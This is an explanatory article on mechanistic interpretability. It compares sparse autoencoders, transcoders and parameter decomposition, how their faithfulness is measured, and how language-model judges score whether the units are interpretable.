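# When more faithful decompositions of neural networks are not easier to interpret

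## What a decomposition is and the two things asked of it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A network first converts its input, such as a stretch of text, into a list of numbers. Each layer then multiplies the list by matrices of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and a neuron is one position in a list that the nonlinear function acts on. Training sets the weights, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs are good, but it doesn't produce an explanation of what each part of the network does.

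Researchers who want to explain a neural network break it into parts, propose what each part does and then check the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out these steps. The first step produces a decomposition, which rewrites the network's activations or weights as a combination of many simpler units. Researchers want a decomposition to describe accurately what the network computes and to have units that a person can understand. A more accurate decomposition is not always easier to understand, although early researchers expected the two qualities to improve together.

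### Why neurons make poor units

Neurons are the obvious units because the network is already divided into them. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In the image network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Among larger units, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, are also polysemantic, and whole layers are too coarse, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

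The leading explanation is superposition. Suppose a network benefits from tracking many properties of its input, called features, and stores each one as a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, on perpendicular axes. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept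 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 leaves a false trace of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour and a negative trace on the other two features. The toy network ends in a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and so removes the negative traces. The positive traces are a tolerable error as long as features seldom occur together, so superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. If the features' directions do not line up with the neurons, each neuron helps represent many features and looks polysemantic.

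Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron can have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token (a word or piece of a word). The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron is on for one feature, and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it is on for two. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to design language models whose neurons each have one meaning, and looked for better units in existing models.

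### Three families of decomposition

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues a few weeks later, trained a small additional network to rebuild a language model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

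Here *x* is the activation vector at one token, *b* is a constant, *dᵢ* is a direction in the dictionary and *fᵢ(x)* is the strength of that direction in *x*. Training penalises the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero. The unit of the decomposition is a latent, which is one direction together with the rule that computes its strength. A latent is active on a token when its strength is above zero. The average number of latents active at one token, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

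An SAE describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how the next layer transforms them. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still lists this as a limitation. The transformation is hard to trace in practice because a language model alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, and an SAE latent is typically a mixture of a great many neurons. To find how a latent before an MLP layer affects a latent after it, a researcher has to follow every one of those neurons through its nonlinear function, and the result holds only for the input being studied.

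Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got round this by training the sparse network on a different target. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

The right-hand side has the same form as before, and a latent is again active when its strength *zᵢ(x)* is above zero. The left-hand side has changed, because the latents now stand in for the layer's computation. The direct influence of one latent on another in a later layer becomes the earlier latent's strength times a number that depends only on the weights and is the same for every input. Before anyone had looked at any text, a similar calculation from the weights alone picked out the tokens *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski* for one latent, which suggested that it responds to Polish and similar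 surnames.

A transcoder of this kind is per-layer, since it writes to one layer. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer *ℓ* is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

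where *a* is the list of latent strengths at layer *ℓ′* and *W* holds the directions those latents write to layer *ℓ*. One latent can thus do work that would otherwise need a chain of similar latents, one per layer, and the resulting diagrams are much shorter. Putting the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model in place of all its MLP layers preserved the top prediction on half of a varied set of prompts.

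Parameter decomposition leaves the activations alone and splits the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tried the idea on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, carried it to a small language model of 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

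$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term of the sum is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, *V*, and writes that amount along another, *U*. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. One subcomponent in the model responds to the eyes of emoticons. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, reports in its *Paper Summary* that when they rewrote this subcomponent's output by hand to favour the letter *o*, the model began to complete its emoticons as shocked faces.

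Defining "active" is less simple here because every subcomponent is always part of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate whether a given input needs a subcomponent. This estimate, called causal importance, ranges from 0 to 1. Removing a subcomponent, wholly or in part, should leave the output unchanged if its causal importance is 0, but not if it is 1. They also use a more local measure, the subcomponent activation, which is the size of what the subcomponent writes. The two measures can disagree because later parts of the network may cancel the effect of a subcomponent that responds strongly to an input. Measured by causal importance, an average token needs 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use. An SAE latent has its own rule for when it is active, while causal importance comes from a separate trained network, which can be wrong.

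### Faithfulness and interpretability

Faithfulness is how accurately a decomposition describes what the network computes. Researchers test it in different ways, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless the reader knows which test was used. Dunefsky and colleagues measure the error in a transcoder's prediction of the layer's output. Braun and colleagues check whether the pieces sum to the original weights. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

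Mechanistic faithfulness is the stricter requirement that a decomposition reproduce the network's own steps. Ameisen and colleagues can add correction terms on a single prompt so that their replacement model gives exactly the original output, but they note that the two models may still produce it by different mechanisms. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list in different ways. Olah thinks the field underrated what changed when it moved from SAEs to transcoders. A readable set of directions that rebuilds the activations is at least a valid guide to what they contain, whereas a transcoder can be just as readable, with a low error, and still misrepresent how the computation works.

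The other requirement is interpretability, which is how well people can understand the units. Researchers usually score it by having a person or a language model describe a unit or recognise when it is active.

There was good reason to expect faithfulness and interpretability to rise together. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation vector is a sum of a few features from a large hidden set. If so, a dictionary that accurately rebuilds each activation vector from a few latents should recover that set. Theoretical results and experiments on artificial data supported this. The recovered latents would be faithful because they are the network's own features, and readable because each stands for one thing. The first measurements were consistent with this, as SAE latents scored higher for interpretability on average than neurons and directions from older statistical methods.

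The argument has two weak steps. The first is from accurate, sparse reconstruction to the network's own features. Karvonen and colleagues observe that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct perfectly by giving every activation vector its own latent, with one active at a time, and yet yield no insight. The second is from the network's features to features people recognise. Elhage and colleagues allow for unfamiliar features. If the protein-folding model AlphaFold relies on some chemical structure that chemists have not yet described, they still count that structure as a feature. Early on, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training runs. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, but found that it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed.

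The distinction is older than SAEs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about explanations of individual decisions by language-processing systems, separated plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning). Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though none of the explanations would reflect the system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility,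 and that faithfulness comes in degrees and needs its own tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same distinction to work on model internals. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also treats readable meaning and mechanistic faithfulness as separate outcomes that need separate evidence.

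The fit with decompositions is not perfect. An interpretability score can measure more than persuasiveness, because it can test a description against the unit's real activity and show that the description is wrong. But it doesn't test whether the unit corresponds to anything in the network, so a decomposition can be interpretable, faithful, both or neither.

| | Readable | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|
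| Faithful | An SAE latent for Arabic script, whose removal worsens the model's predictions of Arabic text (Bricken and colleagues) | A neuron-by-neuron description of the network: exact, very long and full of polysemantic parts (Braun and colleagues) |
| Unfaithful | A transcoder latent that has memorised one data point, in imitation of a network that memorised nothing (Olah) | Random directions in activation space, chosen without regard to the network's computation (Cunningham and colleagues) |

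Two kinds of evidence support the Arabic latent. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The autoencoder's training did not use the model's predictions, so the damage from removing the latent is separate evidence that the model uses what the latent represents.

Olah's latent comes from a transcoder trained on a toy network that computes the absolute value of each input number independently. In the training data, Olah repeated one point, which has a 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent that is active on that point and outputs it whole. Training rewards this because it is sparser than using three latents for the three numbers, but the original network does not treat that point specially. Describing the latent as "active on the repeated point"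 would be correct, and a score based on the latent's activity would not penalize that description.

Random directions are the least well supported of the four examples. Cunningham and colleagues used them as a baseline for interpretability and did not test their faithfulness. SAE latents scored far above the baselines in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer.

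## How faithfulness is tested

Tests of faithfulness compare the original network with a version rebuilt from the decomposition. The weakest tests compare activations at one point in the network. Stronger tests compare predictions, and they are stricter when they use many rebuilt versions instead of one. The strictest tests use an optimiser to search for the rebuilt version that performs worst. A decomposition that does well on one test can still do badly on a stricter one.

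### Matching activations and predictions

For an SAE or a transcoder, the simplest measure is explained variance. It compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the error of always guessing the average activation vector:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here *x* is an activation vector, *x̂* is its reconstruction and *x̄* is the average. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than using the average. A decomposition that misses much of the variation in the activations can't score high. But errors of the same size lower the score equally, even though the network may depend heavily on a direction along which its activations vary little. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) compared several SAE designs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI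 language model. At equal squared error and with 128 latents active, SAEs that keep only the strongest latents damaged the model's predictions less than other designs did.

Loss recovered measures that damage through the prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

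where *H*<sub>orig</sub> is the loss of the intact model, *H*\* is the loss with the reconstruction in place of the original activations, and *H*₀ is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. This catches small errors that matter to the output. Its weakness is the baseline. Zeroing the activations wrecks the model so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. An SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss.

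Gao and colleagues thought this figure flattering and proposed another, pretraining compute recovered. A model's loss falls as its training proceeds, so there is some earlier moment at which the original model was exactly as good as the rebuilt one is now:

$$\text{pretraining compute recovered} = \frac{C(H^*)}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

*C*(*H*\*) is the computation that training had used when the loss first fell to *H*\*. The SAE that scored 98.2% on loss recovered scored 10% on this measure, which means that GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

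Near the top of the scale, the new measure penalizes small increases in loss heavily. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a tiny increase can cancel the improvement gained from a large share of the training compute. The measure also depends on how long the original model trained, so comparisons between models are rough.

An SAE with one latent for every activation vector would get a perfect score on all three measures. Karvonen and colleagues regard accuracy at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

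### Why matching outputs is not enough

Every piece of a parameter decomposition is always present in the weights, so researchers have to remove the unneeded pieces deliberately. The basic test keeps the pieces that an input needs, removes all the others together, and checks that the output survives:

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S(x)} \theta_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta)$$

The right-hand side is the network's output on input *x* with its full weights *θ*. The left-hand side uses only the components *θ<sub>c</sub>* in *S*(*x*), the set that the decomposition marks as causally important for *x*. Measuring an SAE's loss recovered is a version of this test, since inactive latents add nothing to a reconstruction. A decomposition fails if its active units are too few, or the wrong ones, to produce the output.

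Bushnaq and colleagues use an invented decomposition to show how little else the faithfulness test rules out. For every data point *x* in the training set, it has a component *θ<sub>x</sub>* that gives the network's exact output on *x* by itself. This component has a causal importance of 1 on *x* and 0 on every other input. A final component, equal to the original weights minus all the other components, has a causal importance of 0 everywhere.

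This decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. It scores very well because its components sum exactly to the original weights, only one is active on any data point, and its output matches the network's on every training example. But building it requires only the network's outputs and no knowledge of the network's internals, so it can't show how the network computes those outputs, and it won't work on new data.

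Ordinary training can also produce a replacement that matches a network's output but computes it differently. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders to replace all four MLP layers of their 67-million-parameter model at once and reproduce the model's final output. During training, some transcoders received clean activations from the original model, while others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A transcoder that had learned what its layer does would perform about equally well with either kind of input.

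These did not. Transcoders trained on clean activations raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on clean activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could pass from one to the next. Transcoders trained with the errors did well with them (an increase of 0.32 at best) and badly without them (1.6 to 2.2). They had learned partly to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original layers never have to do. (Transcoders that misdescribe a network even without such interactions come up in a later section.)

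The parameter decomposition of the same model raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. This stability probably comes partly from its training, which included many similar disruptions. The best transcoders still did better under the conditions they were trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues regard that gap as an expected downside of faithfulness, since a decomposition that has not learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors will do worse than one that has.

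### Removing units in any combination

The lookup table fails once the test varies which components it removes. On input *x*, the test might keep *θ<sub>x</sub>* and also leave in one other made-up component, *θ<sub>y</sub>*. Since *θ<sub>y</sub>* has a causal importance of 0 on *x*, leaving it in should not change the output. But *θ<sub>y</sub>* was not constructed to meet this requirement, so in general the output will change.

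Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, had already turned this idea into a general condition. They multiply each subcomponent by a number called a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

Here *g<sub>c</sub>* is the subcomponent's causal importance on the input, and *r<sub>c</sub>* is free to take any value in its range. If the causal importance is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If it is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the test may remove the subcomponent, keep it or weaken it. With *W′*(*r*) for the weights rebuilt using these masks, the condition is

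$$f(x \mid W'(r)) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every } r$$

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 definition of mechanistic faithfulness requires that every set of components that includes the causally important ones be enough to produce the network's output. Readers of both papers could confuse this with the 2025 meaning of "faithfulness", which was only that the components sum to the original weights. The later paper calls that property parameter faithfulness, and the lookup table has it.

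The stricter condition also detects components that cancel each other out. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the basic test could mark both as unneeded. The stricter condition counts both as causally important because removing only one changes the output.

A decomposition that meets the condition has a further advantage, which is that explanations of single inputs can be combined. If the set *S*₁ explains the output on *x*₁ and *S*₂ explains the output on *x*₂, then the two sets together must still give the right output on both:

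$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_c\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1} \theta_c\Big)$$

and likewise for *x*₂. A researcher could in principle start with a few prompts and build up to an account of the whole network. With the lookup table, adding the second explanation would spoil the first.

Lucius Bushnaq has also described mechanistic faithfulness in terms of interventions. By his definition, any change a researcher makes to the decomposition, such as ablating a unit, must correspond to a change in the original network's weights. If a network has mechanisms A, B and C, some setting of its weights must run A and B without C, another must run C alone, and so on. The definition has to refer to weights because a researcher can always reproduce the change in the activations, by computing the altered decomposition's output and pasting it into the network.

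For example, suppose that a layer multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5, and that the network stores three features in those two dimensions, as directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ at 120 degrees to one another. By Bushnaq's definition the layer contains one mechanism, however many features pass through it. It can't be split into three units that each multiply one feature by 5, because no change to the matrix can switch off the unit for *v*₁ alone. The three directions sum to zero, so *v*₁ = −(*v*₂ + *v*₃), and any matrix that multiplies *v*₂ and *v*₃ by 5 must do the same to *v*₁. The matrices of the three units also add up to one that multiplies by 7.5 instead of 5.

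Parameter decomposition assumes more than this definition requires. There must be weights for every combination of mechanisms, and those weights must also add up, so that the weights for A and B plus the weights for C give the whole network. It is unclear whether trained networks are built this way. A ReLU neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, so removing one input changes the point at which the others activate it. Some theoretical constructions of computation in superposition have weights that add up this way, but they are not trained networks.

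### From random to worst-case removals

Nobody can check the condition for every *r*, because 9,767 subcomponents are unneeded for an average token in the 67-million-parameter model. Even if each is either fully removed or fully kept, there are 2<sup>9,767</sup> combinations. The 2025 method therefore draws the values of *r* at random. Bushnaq and colleagues report how well the 2026 decomposition does with random masks and with several simpler choices. None of the rebuilt versions includes the remainder Δ, the part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out.

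| Treatment of the subcomponents | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random partial removal of the unneeded ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
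| Only those with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The same decomposition thus scores anywhere from 8% to 82%. The highest figure comes from removing only Δ, so it shows that the subcomponents nearly sum to the original weights but doesn't test whether the causal importances are right. The figures from 8% to 12% measure the model when it runs on roughly the pieces that are necessary according to the decomposition. Loss recovered would have hidden nearly all of this variation. A uniform guess among the model's 50,277 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and against that baseline even the bottom row recovers 96%.

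Random removal gives a better score here than removing everything unneeded, even though it seems stricter because it tries many combinations. A random mask for an unneeded subcomponent averages one half, so a typical draw leaves about half of the supposedly irrelevant material in place and rarely comes close to removing all of it. The condition covers both cases, but the average score over random draws can be good even when particular combinations fail badly.

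Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the scores in the lower rows are informative only because training did not optimize for them. If the training objective had included the causal importances as masks, nearly perfect reconstruction would have been trivial and would not have meant that the decomposition captured more of the network.

To find the bad combinations, they replace the random draws with a search:

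$$\max_{r}\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\, f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big)$$

*B* is the number of texts in a batch, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The search starts from some choice of *r*. An adversarial step finds the small changes to *r* that would increase the divergence most, makes them, and resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. Subcomponents with a causal importance of 1 stay fully on, so the search can increase the divergence only through subcomponents that the decomposition treats as wholly or partly unneeded.

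The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses a shorter search of this kind during training. Evaluation starts a fresh search on each batch, because the decomposition might have learned to make the training search get stuck. The results below are from 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
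| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. After 20 adversarial steps, the altered model still writes somewhat coherent text, but after 320 its divergence is more than half that of the model with no weights. Removing certain sets of "unneeded" subcomponents therefore destroys the model's behaviour. A report that a decomposition is adversarially robust is of little use unless it gives the number of steps.

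The adversarial search can also reveal failures that random removal misses. When Bushnaq and colleagues studied why the model predicts *her* after "The princess lost", they found six subcomponents that gave the word a probability of 0.97 under random masks but less than 0.0005 under adversarial ones. Most methods for finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour use random replacements or remove as much as they can while preserving the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think their result casts some doubt on the faithfulness of what those methods find. This doubt is reasonable, but the evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model.

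Some poor decompositions would get a perfect score on the adversarial test. For example, a decomposition that treats the whole network as a single component with a causal importance of 1 on every input passes because there is nothing to remove. VPD therefore also has penalties that favour few active subcomponents and simple ones. A less extreme case is a layer with several mechanisms that are all in use on every token. No ablation test of this kind would force a decomposition to separate them, because all of them are always needed. After a reader suggested that the circuits most worth understanding might be in use on a great many tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues accepted in the discussion of their paper that their method would have trouble with a layer containing many circuits that are always in use.

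### How strict the test should be

Full robustness may be too much to require. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using a theoretical model in which a network has more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of them on any input. The unused circuits still disturb the result slightly, some raising it and some lowering it, but the disturbances are unrelated, so they mostly cancel. Suppose there are 10,000 unused circuits and each adds either 1 or −1 at random. Their total is typically about 100 in size. A search that can remove any of them will remove those that add −1 and keep the rest, which brings the total to about 5,000 and ruins the output. Yet a description of the network that included only the few circuits it was using would seem correct.

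Their first reply is to limit the search. In evaluation, it must use the same values of *r* for every text in the batch, so it can't tailor its removals to the accidental noise in one of them. It can still find systematic flaws, meaning removals that should be harmless but change the output on many texts. This is closer to how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove one fixed set of subcomponents and expect the model to behave as before on everything else. That set is very unlikely to match the noise in an unrelated text, and if it did, the edit would go wrong on that text and few others.

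Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest a practical standard. A decomposition is robust enough if it is unlikely to break under the removals that researchers are likely to make on the inputs they care about. They concede that the unused circuits in the theoretical model are somewhat involved in the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful, but it is far shorter. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is necessary.

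The practical standard is sensible, but it makes faithfulness depend on what someone plans to do with the decomposition, and it doesn't specify how many steps to search before stopping. It also relies on small interference being negligible. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, suggest that whether one can analyze a whole network may depend on whether one can ignore weights that arise from interference.

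The test is strict partly because VPD tests each rank-one subcomponent separately. Its search may remove one subcomponent and keep another even when both belong to the same larger mechanism, which could not happen if the two were tested as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

None of this fully explains away the divergence of 40.2. The search that produced it had to use the same set of removals for 128 texts, so noise peculiar to a single text cannot fully explain it. Bushnaq and colleagues list the result among the limitations of their decomposition and expect that it can be made much more robust. They are also unsure whether it is robust enough now for explanations of single inputs to combine into an account of the whole model, which was the main reason for adopting the strict condition.

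## How language models score interpretability

A large decomposition can have millions of units, far more than people can examine, so researchers usually have language models score them, a procedure called automated interpretability, or autointerp. One model, the explainer, looks at text on which a unit is active and writes a short description. Another model, the judge, reads the description and predicts where the unit will be active in other text. The better the predictions, the higher the unit's interpretability score.

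### From active examples to an explanation

The first step is to run the network on a large sample of text and record where each unit is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used 10 million tokens. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30% of the latents in each layer were active 200 times or fewer, and half of those were never active. Researchers often exclude rarely active units at this point. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, skipped any latent that was active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. Average scores therefore describe the more frequently active units.

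Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets for each latent. Each snippet was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Explaining a million latents this way would cost about $200.

The choice of snippets affects the explanation. For one latent, the snippets with the strongest activity led the explainer to describe buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Snippets from the whole range of strengths also included "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and they led to a broader description that predicted the latent's activity better (93% correct instead of 74%). For another latent, the strongest snippets worked better. They led to a description about food and leftovers that was 89% correct, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that was 54% correct, close to guessing. A unit with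 a clear meaning can therefore score low because the explainer described it poorly.

### Five scores and their chance levels

Simulation is the oldest of the five scores described here. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it for neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAEs. The judge reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the unit will be active on each token *t*. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths *s* and the real ones *a*:

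$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A perfect simulation score is 1, and chance is 0. Cunningham and colleagues tested each latent on ten fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11, for a latent described as "actions performed by a subject or object", and 0.57, for one described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. Scores were much lower when all the fragments were random, so a simulation score means little unless the report of it also describes the test texts.

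Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues proposed detection as a cheaper alternative, in which the judge only has to decide whether a whole text activates the unit. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score as the share of correct answers on *M* texts:

$$\text{detection} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the text activates the unit and 0 if not, *ŷ* is the judge's answer, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. Chance is 0.5 if half the texts are active. If only a quarter are, a judge that always answers "no" scores 0.75. Some researchers avoid this problem by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a random active text above a random inactive one, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no answers this works out as

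$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active texts accepted} + \text{share of inactive texts rejected})$$

and chance is always 0.5.

Fuzzing uses the same formulas but tests individual tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chance is again 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues paired latents with random explanations, the median score was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a common setting for both scores, with 50 active and 50 random texts of 32 tokens each.

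Purity reverses the task. In the version that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use, the judge rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the explanation, from 0 to 2. The researchers discard the texts rated 1 and sort the others by how strongly they activate the unit. The score is the average precision:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k\, y_k$$

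Here *n* is the number of texts, *P* is how many of them express the concept, *y<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the text with the *k*th strongest activation does, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the first *k* texts that do. Purity is 1 if every text with the concept activates the unit more strongly than every text without it. Ordering the texts at random gives a purity of roughly *P*/*n*, so the same score can be good in one sample and poor in another.

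Intruder detection needs no explanation. In the procedure of Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the judge sees five short texts. Four activate the unit at similar strength, and the fifth activates other units but not this one. The active tokens are marked, and the intruder has marks on random tokens so that it doesn't stand out. The score is the share of trials in which the judge picks the intruder:

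$$\text{intruder detection} = \frac{\text{correct choices}}{\text{trials}}$$

With five texts to choose from, chance accuracy is 0.2. Paulo and Belrose wanted to avoid confusing the quality of a unit's explanation with the unit's interpretability. They also question whether an interpretable unit must have a meaning that fits in a sentence. They consider it enough that a person can tell intuitively which texts belong.

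### When the scores disagree

Detection and intruder detection can give the same unit very different scores. Suppose a unit is active equally often on recipes, chess moves, tax forms and weather reports, and the explainer lists all four. In detection, the judge reads ten texts that activate the unit and ten that don't. It accepts nine of the first ten and rejects nine of the others, wrongly accepting one about kitchen equipment. The score is (9 + 9)/20 = 0.9.

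In intruder detection, the judge is not given the list of topics that activate the feature. One trial might contain four texts that activate it (a soup recipe, a chess opening, a line from a tax form and a storm warning) and a football report as the intruder, which stands out no more than the others. All four active texts share a topic in only 1 trial in 64, so the judge mostly has to guess. If it finds the intruder in 3 trials out of 10, the score is 0.3, barely above the 0.2 expected by chance.

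A unit can also score low on detection but high on the intruder test. For example, the explainer might describe a unit that is active on sarcastic praise as "positive product reviews". With this description, the judge might accept 5 of 10 active texts and reject 7 of 10 inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.6. But the judge might still find the intruder in 9 of 10 trials, because the four sarcastic remarks are obviously alike.

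Real latents also get conflicting scores. In work by Paulo and colleagues, a latent with the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs are so common that the explanation did not help it pick out the right texts. Another latent, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required the judge to identify which part of the address was active. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.73 with detection scores and 0.75 with simulation scores, while the correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

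### What the scores leave out

All five scores measure whether the inputs that activate a unit form a category that a language model can describe or recognise. They don't measure what the unit does to the rest of the network. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words connected with reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6, although its effect is easy to describe. (Other scores test explanations against the model's behaviour.)

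Weak activity also gets little attention. When the explainer is given only the strongest examples, its descriptions are less accurate on weaker ones. To test whether weak and strong activity mean the same thing, Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same latent and asked it to find the one that did so at a different strength. It found a text from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest tenth 51% of the time. If most latents marked only the presence of one concept, the rate should have been close to the 20% expected from guessing. An explanation that scores well on strong examples may therefore describe only part of what a unit responds to.

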